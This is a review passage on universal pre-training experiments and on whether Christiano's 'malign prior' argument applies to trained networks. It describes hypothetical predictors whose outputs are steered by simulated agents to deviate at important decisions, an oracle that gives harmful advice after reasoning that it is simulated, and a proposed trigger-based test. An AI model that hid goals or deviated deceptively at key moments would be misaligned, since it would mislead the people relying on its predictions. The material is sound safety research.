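Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, used randomly initialised LSTMs as the programs. These networks turn strings of random characters into partly predictable ones. Bloem passed the results through further random LSTMs to add more structure, then trained Transformers of four sizes on about 20 million of the resulting sequences. The simplicity of the data therefore comes from networks with random weights.

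Bloem then tested the Transformers on other data without further training. On Wikipedia text, a German book and two collections of computer code, they did much better than a simple Markov model fitted to the same context of up to 512 characters. Larger Transformers did better than smaller ones. On most of the artificial test data, however, the Markov model did better. One of these tests repeatedly showed six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse order. A perfect predictor would need only 0.5 bits per character, but the Transformers did not solve it.

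Bloem also tried using the universal machine of Grau-Moya and colleagues to generate the data. It gave worse results than the LSTMs, even with limits on memory, program length and running time up to 250 times as high. Bloem suggests the LSTMs may fit natural language better, or may get more computation done in the same time because they run efficiently on graphics chips. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the program distribution.

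Bloem proves that repeated passes through random LSTMs can imitate a universal machine for any fixed number of steps, but the guaranteed weight shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Bloem calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement for the method as tested.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, made a cleaner comparison. They trained two Transformers together from random weights. The generator writes programs in a language similar to BrainPhoque, and the learner predicts the programs' output. Unlike BrainPhoque as Grau-Moya and colleagues used it, the language lets programs read random input, so the data include sources that involve chance.

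The generator receives a reward for programs that suit the learner's current stage. The researchers calculate this reward by comparing how a program's output would change the learner's weights with how the weights have actually changed over the second half of training so far. Output the learner has already mastered would hardly change the weights, and pure noise would tend to change them in unrelated directions, so the reward for either should be small.

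For comparison, the researchers trained learners on programs from a fixed universal prior, which uses the same language but picks every instruction with equal probability. The table shows the log-loss of learners with about a million parameters on data that neither method used for training. A predictor that gives all 256 possible bytes the same probability scores 8 bits per byte.

| Test data | Learned program distribution | Fixed universal prior |
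|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Formal mathematics | 3.38 | 7.39 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Images | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

On web text, the fixed prior gave almost no advantage over guessing, and it improved far more slowly with more computing power. The choice of programs clearly mattered. When Cowsik and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the programs, the loss on web text rose from 5.34 to 5.96. When they reversed the sign of the reward, it rose to 10.62, which is worse than guessing.

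One reason may be that useful programs are extremely rare under the fixed prior. The researchers drew 164 million programs from it and looked for outputs that follow simple mathematical rules. They found 1,526 arithmetic sequences, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. The generator, which made about 1,000 new programs per round, had produced all of these by round 512 of training.

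The learners also differed in how well they learned tasks from examples in the input. After enough examples, the learner trained through self-play almost always reversed strings, followed a series of stack operations and looked up pairs in a list correctly. It also improved at adding numbers and at finding the largest or smallest of several numbers. The learner trained on the fixed prior learned little from the examples in any of these six tasks.

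The comparison is limited because all the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used the loss on web text and DNA to choose training settings, although they never trained the models on either. The result is consistent with Solomonoff's bound, which allows a very large total error on sources with long programs.

Still, both methods could draw on every program in a universal language, and the learners had the same architecture, so neither universality nor the network's own simplicity bias can explain the difference between the methods. For networks of this size, universality alone helped very little on real data.

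Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on strings from randomly generated grammars, which build sequences out of nested phrases. These learners did worse than self-play on images, music, audio and speech, but better on text and code. Such grammars cannot produce every computable pattern, yet on text and code they beat both sources that used a universal language.

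## Whether the malign prior argument applies to trained networks

Grau-Moya and colleagues treat the universal prior as an ideal for networks to approximate. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the prior itself may be dangerous. It gives weight to programs that simulate whole universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent agents. If the agents worked out that someone was using the prior to make decisions, they could arrange their program's output to influence that person. Christiano called such a prior "malign". A network that matched it perfectly would make the same manipulated predictions.

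The debate has taken place mostly in blog posts and forum comments, and nobody appears to have turned the argument into a proof.

### How a short program could manipulate a prediction

The universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program keeps its weight even if it would take trillions of years to run. Conway's Game of Life is a standard example of a universe that a very short program can simulate. It is a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on, and patterns in it can carry out any computation. One informal estimate is that a program for a Game of Life universe with intelligent inhabitants would take about 16 bytes: about 6 for the rules, 8 for the starting pattern, and 2 to specify which cell to read as the program's output and how often. The estimate assumes a programming language in which the Game of Life is unusually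 short to write, and nobody knows whether such a small starting pattern would ever lead to life.

From there, the argument has five steps:

1. Intelligent agents evolve in some of these universes, and some of them care about what happens in other universes.
2. They discover that a short program generates their own universe. They infer that the universal prior gives it weight, and that the program's output comes from some part of their universe that they may be able to control.
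3. They work out where people in other universes use the prior to make important decisions, and what data those people will have seen.
4. They write that data wherever the program is likely to read its output. Their program therefore predicts correctly and keeps its weight.
5. When the decision comes, they write a continuation that leads to the choice they want.

Likewise, in the toy case with two programs, the 5-bit program predicts 0101 correctly, so it dominates the next prediction even if the 9-bit program is the true source.

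One might object that a program that predicts correctly and then deviates must be longer than one that simply predicts correctly. Defenders reply that the program doesn't have to spell out the deviation, because it only has to simulate the universe, and the agents in it decide when to deviate.

Solomonoff's bound doesn't rule this out either. Suppose the agents' program is 10 bits shorter than the true one and so has about 1,000 times the weight. When it deviates, the true continuation gets a probability of about 1/1,000, which adds about 10 bits to the log-loss and eliminates the agents' program from the mixture. The agents may need only one such error at the right moment, and if the true program is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows 100 times as much loss.

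### Why the agents might need fewer bits than the truth

A program has to print the predictor's observations. The true program must therefore specify the laws of physics, where in the universe the observer is, and how to read the data from its sensor. The agents' program must specify their universe and its output rule, but the agents can find the observer themselves.

They also don't need to predict well everywhere. One estimate supposes that someone uses a version of the prior that favours them in only one universe in a million to one in a billion, so they care only about those universes. If they also care about only one decision in a thousand, concentrating on these cases gives them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. A 30-bit advantage multiplies a program's weight by about a billion.

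Cole Wyeth had rejected the argument, but he partly reversed his view in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He points out that Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Its data could come from the inside of a star. The true program therefore needs bits to specify that the sensor is attached to a robot or a brain. Agents who are interested only in decision makers get most of this information without using those bits.

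Wyeth compares the reasoning to "I think, therefore God exists". A being surprised to be a thinking thing rather than a rock might conclude that some other thinking thing wanted it to exist. Wyeth now believes Solomonoff induction would give more weight to this kind of argument than people do.

Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The agents' universe must be simple, but intelligent life must also evolve there fairly early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify. The inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power and care strongly about other universes, and they may have to coordinate with agents elsewhere who want something different. The universe they want to influence must be computable too. Moments with short descriptions also become rarer as time passes, since fewer than 2^k moments can have descriptions shorter than k bits. A predictor that sees no intervention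 should gradually stop expecting one, although this could take many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

An informal estimate from 2022 suggests that the answer depends on how many people use the prior. If only one person in a universe ever does, the agents can pick out that person just by looking for a user, while the true program has to distinguish the person from everyone else. If everyone uses it, the agents need about as many bits as the true program to pick out one user, plus more bits to specify their own universe. Its author expected to find the prior harmless but concluded that it is malign for rare and important uses.

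### Can the agents know enough to interfere?

About five years after his original post, Christiano retold the argument as a story in the discussion of *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. In the story, a civilisation discovers that its physics is a Turing machine with 22 states and devotes a tiny fraction of its resources to influencing whoever might be running that machine.

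A critic in the same discussion objected that the inhabitants could not know how the machine turns events in their world into output. If the machine has 80 output instructions, and each one could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", there are 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The inhabitants could only guess, however intelligent they are, because nothing they can observe would reduce that uncertainty.

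Christiano replied that the true hypothesis faces the same problem, because very few output rules read the data from one particular camera on Earth. The agents can ignore the rules that produce garbage and try many of the others at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter, controlling the most energetic events in their universe or building a quadrillion cameras. He also argued that agents who are unsure whether to try could do so with a probability of 1%, which would put their program at a disadvantage of only about 7 bits.

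He is right that only the comparison between the two programs matters, but nobody has calculated it. One critic's rough tally gives the agents' route about 96 bits, including 40 for guessing an output they can control, and gives only 30 bits to a program that has the preference for important decisions built in and contains no agents. The ranges around these guesses overlap, at 47 to 277 bits for the first and 18 to 100 for the second. If the shorter program exists, the prior would get the advantage of focusing on important decisions without the manipulation.

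The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The agents live in a universe that a computer can simulate, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They can influence the exact prior, but they can't predict its users well enough to exploit them. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they couldn't influence the approximation. It would favour fast programs, so it would give little weight to a program that has to simulate a whole universe before it prints anything useful.

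Simulation is also circular, because the agents would have to simulate a world whose predictor runs their own universe as one of its programs. Each level runs more slowly than the one outside it, so by the time their simulation reached the moment when the predictor reads their output, that moment would already be in their past.

Commenters replied that the agents could reason about the predictor without simulating it. One gave the example of an expert advising a government, who can anticipate how officials will judge rival experts without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist responded that in some physical problems a small approximation changes the result completely, and argued that self-reference could have the same effect here. The commenter who gave the expert example thought this unlikely, because a chess program can play well even with a crude model of how its opponent thinks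 about it. Another commenter suggested that a predictor and agents who reason about each other might settle on random noise, which would leave the agents with nothing useful to send. The participants agreed that the question needs a proper mathematical model, which none of them had.

David Matolcsi tries to avoid these difficulties in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the consequences of decisions. Humans ask it whether their president will look back with approval on a war with a neighbouring alien civilisation. Ordinary reasoning gives the answer yes, but the oracle decides that it is probably in a simulation, since simulating an oracle at a crucial moment takes few resources. It also infers that the likely simulators share the aliens' values and would show it a disappointed president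 if it recommended war, so it advises surrender.

Matolcsi mostly blames the question the humans asked, because they wanted a good decision but asked for a probability. Suppose the oracle assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation, but the decision matters 10,000 times as much in the real world. Weighted by importance, the real world counts about 100 times as much as the simulation, so the oracle should advise as if the war were real.

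This helps only if the system knows what is important. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* warns that agents could exploit any mistake in the weights. For example, instead of running simulations, they could build real planets that resemble Earth and give those planets access to a region of space that the system wrongly considers valuable. The weighting also changes only how one uses a prediction, so it would not correct a network trained just to predict the next symbol.

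### Would a network inherit the problem?

Matolcsi's version suggests that the danger is not limited to Solomonoff induction. One defender of the argument reduces it to three conditions:

- The predictor favours simple explanations.
- Its hypotheses are about its own observations, rather than about a world in which the predictor is one object among many.
- It has enough reasoning power to work out which simulators are likely and what they would want.

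Networks trained on program data meet the first two conditions. Both the data and the networks' own tendencies favour simple patterns, and the networks learn only to predict their own input. Whether the argument applies therefore depends on the third condition. A network could meet it if either the programs that generated its training data contain agents or the network learns to do the reasoning itself.

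The first way follows, in the limit, from Grau-Moya and colleagues' theory. A network that matched their target, the normalised universal prior, would make all the same predictions, including any manipulated ones.

Limiting the length and running time of programs doesn't remove the problem in principle. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post pointed out that a computable prior over a finite set of programs could still include universes with clever agents. Another commenter, on Wyeth's post, described a version of Solomonoff induction restricted to programs up to a certain length and running time. Its total error exceeds that of any program within those limits by at most that program's length, so it keeps a form of Solomonoff's guarantee.

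That commenter found the guarantee reassuring. A critic replied that a program with goals of its own can also predict very well on average and save its few errors for the moments that matter, and offered to pay about $400 for a convincing explanation of why the bound rules this out. The critic is right, because the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur. However, a time limit would exclude the true hypothesis and most simulated civilisations, because simulating our universe would take far too long. The remaining programs would be efficient shortcuts, and a malign one would have to predict at least as well as the harmless ones.

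### The networks of 2024

The programs in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments ran for at most 1,000 steps on a tape of 200 cells, which is far too little to simulate agents. A 14-by-14 Game of Life grid would almost fill the tape. Checking the eight neighbours of every cell would take 1,568 visits, so a straightforward program could not finish even one update.

The outputs were also very short. A sequence of 256 symbols, each with 17 possible values, holds about 130 bytes. The informal estimate behind the 16-byte universe assumes that the observations leading up to an important decision contain about a megabyte, which is thousands of times more.

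Even without these limits, the networks would almost certainly never have seen such a program's output. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how quickly programs become rare. Under uniform sampling, a particular program of k instructions has a probability of 7^(−k), and the training set contained 64 million samples:

| Length of program | Expected appearances in 64 million samples |
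|---|---|
| 8 instructions | 11 |
| 9 instructions | 1.6 |
| 10 instructions | 0.23 |
| 12 instructions | 0.005 |

A given ten-instruction program therefore had roughly an 80% chance of never appearing. Many programs share an output, so a particular output can be much more common than any one program that prints it. But if a program that simulates a universe were 16 bytes (128 bits) long, it would appear on average only once in about 5 × 10^30 training sets of this size.

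The network might also fail to reproduce the prior's manipulated predictions because the histories that lead to them are rare. The agents' advantage appears only after the predictor has seen a long and specific history, which would almost never occur in training. By Li and Teng's result on rare sources, even a network with a small average error could be far from the exact prior on such a history. The network fails to inherit the prior's guarantees for the same reason.

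Longer running times and better samplers would weaken these protections. A generator like the one Cowsik and colleagues trained searches for programs that help the learner, so a program's rarity under uniform sampling no longer determines how often the learner will see its output. However, the generator would tend to produce simulated civilisations only if their output helped the learner more than the output of programs that need much less compute.

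### Networks that do the reasoning themselves

A large network might also meet the third condition without seeing a simulated universe, by learning to reason about what simulators would do, as the oracle does in Matolcsi's story. *Some problems with making induction benign* argues that penalising slow programs may not prevent this, because a program that reasons abstractly can be both short and fast. A commenter there doubted that such reasoning could identify the agents' message without simulating them. This is the gap nostalgebraist identified, and nobody has shown how to close it.

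The post also suggests that the problem affects convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions, if they are large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life. It credits Christiano with the idea that networks without shared weights are "probably benign", because every step of computation then needs its own parameters, so the description of a simulation must grow with the number of steps it runs. The networks of Grau-Moya and colleagues do share weights. Recurrent networks reuse theirs at every symbol, and standard Transformers reuse theirs at every position but have separate weights in each layer. By this standard, design alone does not make any of them safe, although the small networks in the experiments had far too little capacity for this kind of reasoning.

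Limited capacity is a weak basis for long-term safety because developers keep increasing capacity. But there is another reason to expect less trouble from trained networks than from ideal Solomonoff induction. As a commenter on nostalgebraist's post noted, a malign program has to predict more efficiently than the system that contains it. This is easy in Solomonoff induction, which searches through every program regardless of how much computation that takes. Training pushes a network to use its limited computation well, and reasoning about distant simulators takes a lot of computation to predict the next symbol. This pressure is imperfect, so it makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out.

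AI safety researchers disagree about whether a simplicity prior in ordinary networks would be desirable. In one forum debate, one side called such a prior good news for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The other side based its hope for alignment on networks not having one.

The hopeful view is plausible if honest prediction is simpler than prediction that serves a hidden goal. This resembles the objection that a deviating program must be longer, and the same reply applies. A system with its own goal can decide when to deviate, so the deviation doesn't need a separate description. But this reply works only if the network has already learned such a goal.

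The experiments with random weights show that networks tend to favour simple functions. This doesn't settle whether the malign prior argument applies to trained networks, because the argument depends on a more specific preference for short programs, even ones that run for an enormous time. A standard Transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each symbol, so it can't fully have that preference. It can carry out longer reasoning by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, but the networks trained on program data couldn't do this.

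Nobody appears to have tested a program-trained network for this failure. Grau-Moya and colleagues measured average log-loss, which would hardly change if a network made one bad prediction after a rare opening. Researchers could run a first test without simulated agents by adding programs to the training data that imitate a common source and then deviate after a rare signal. They could then compare the probability the network gives the deviation with the probability the exact mixture would give it.
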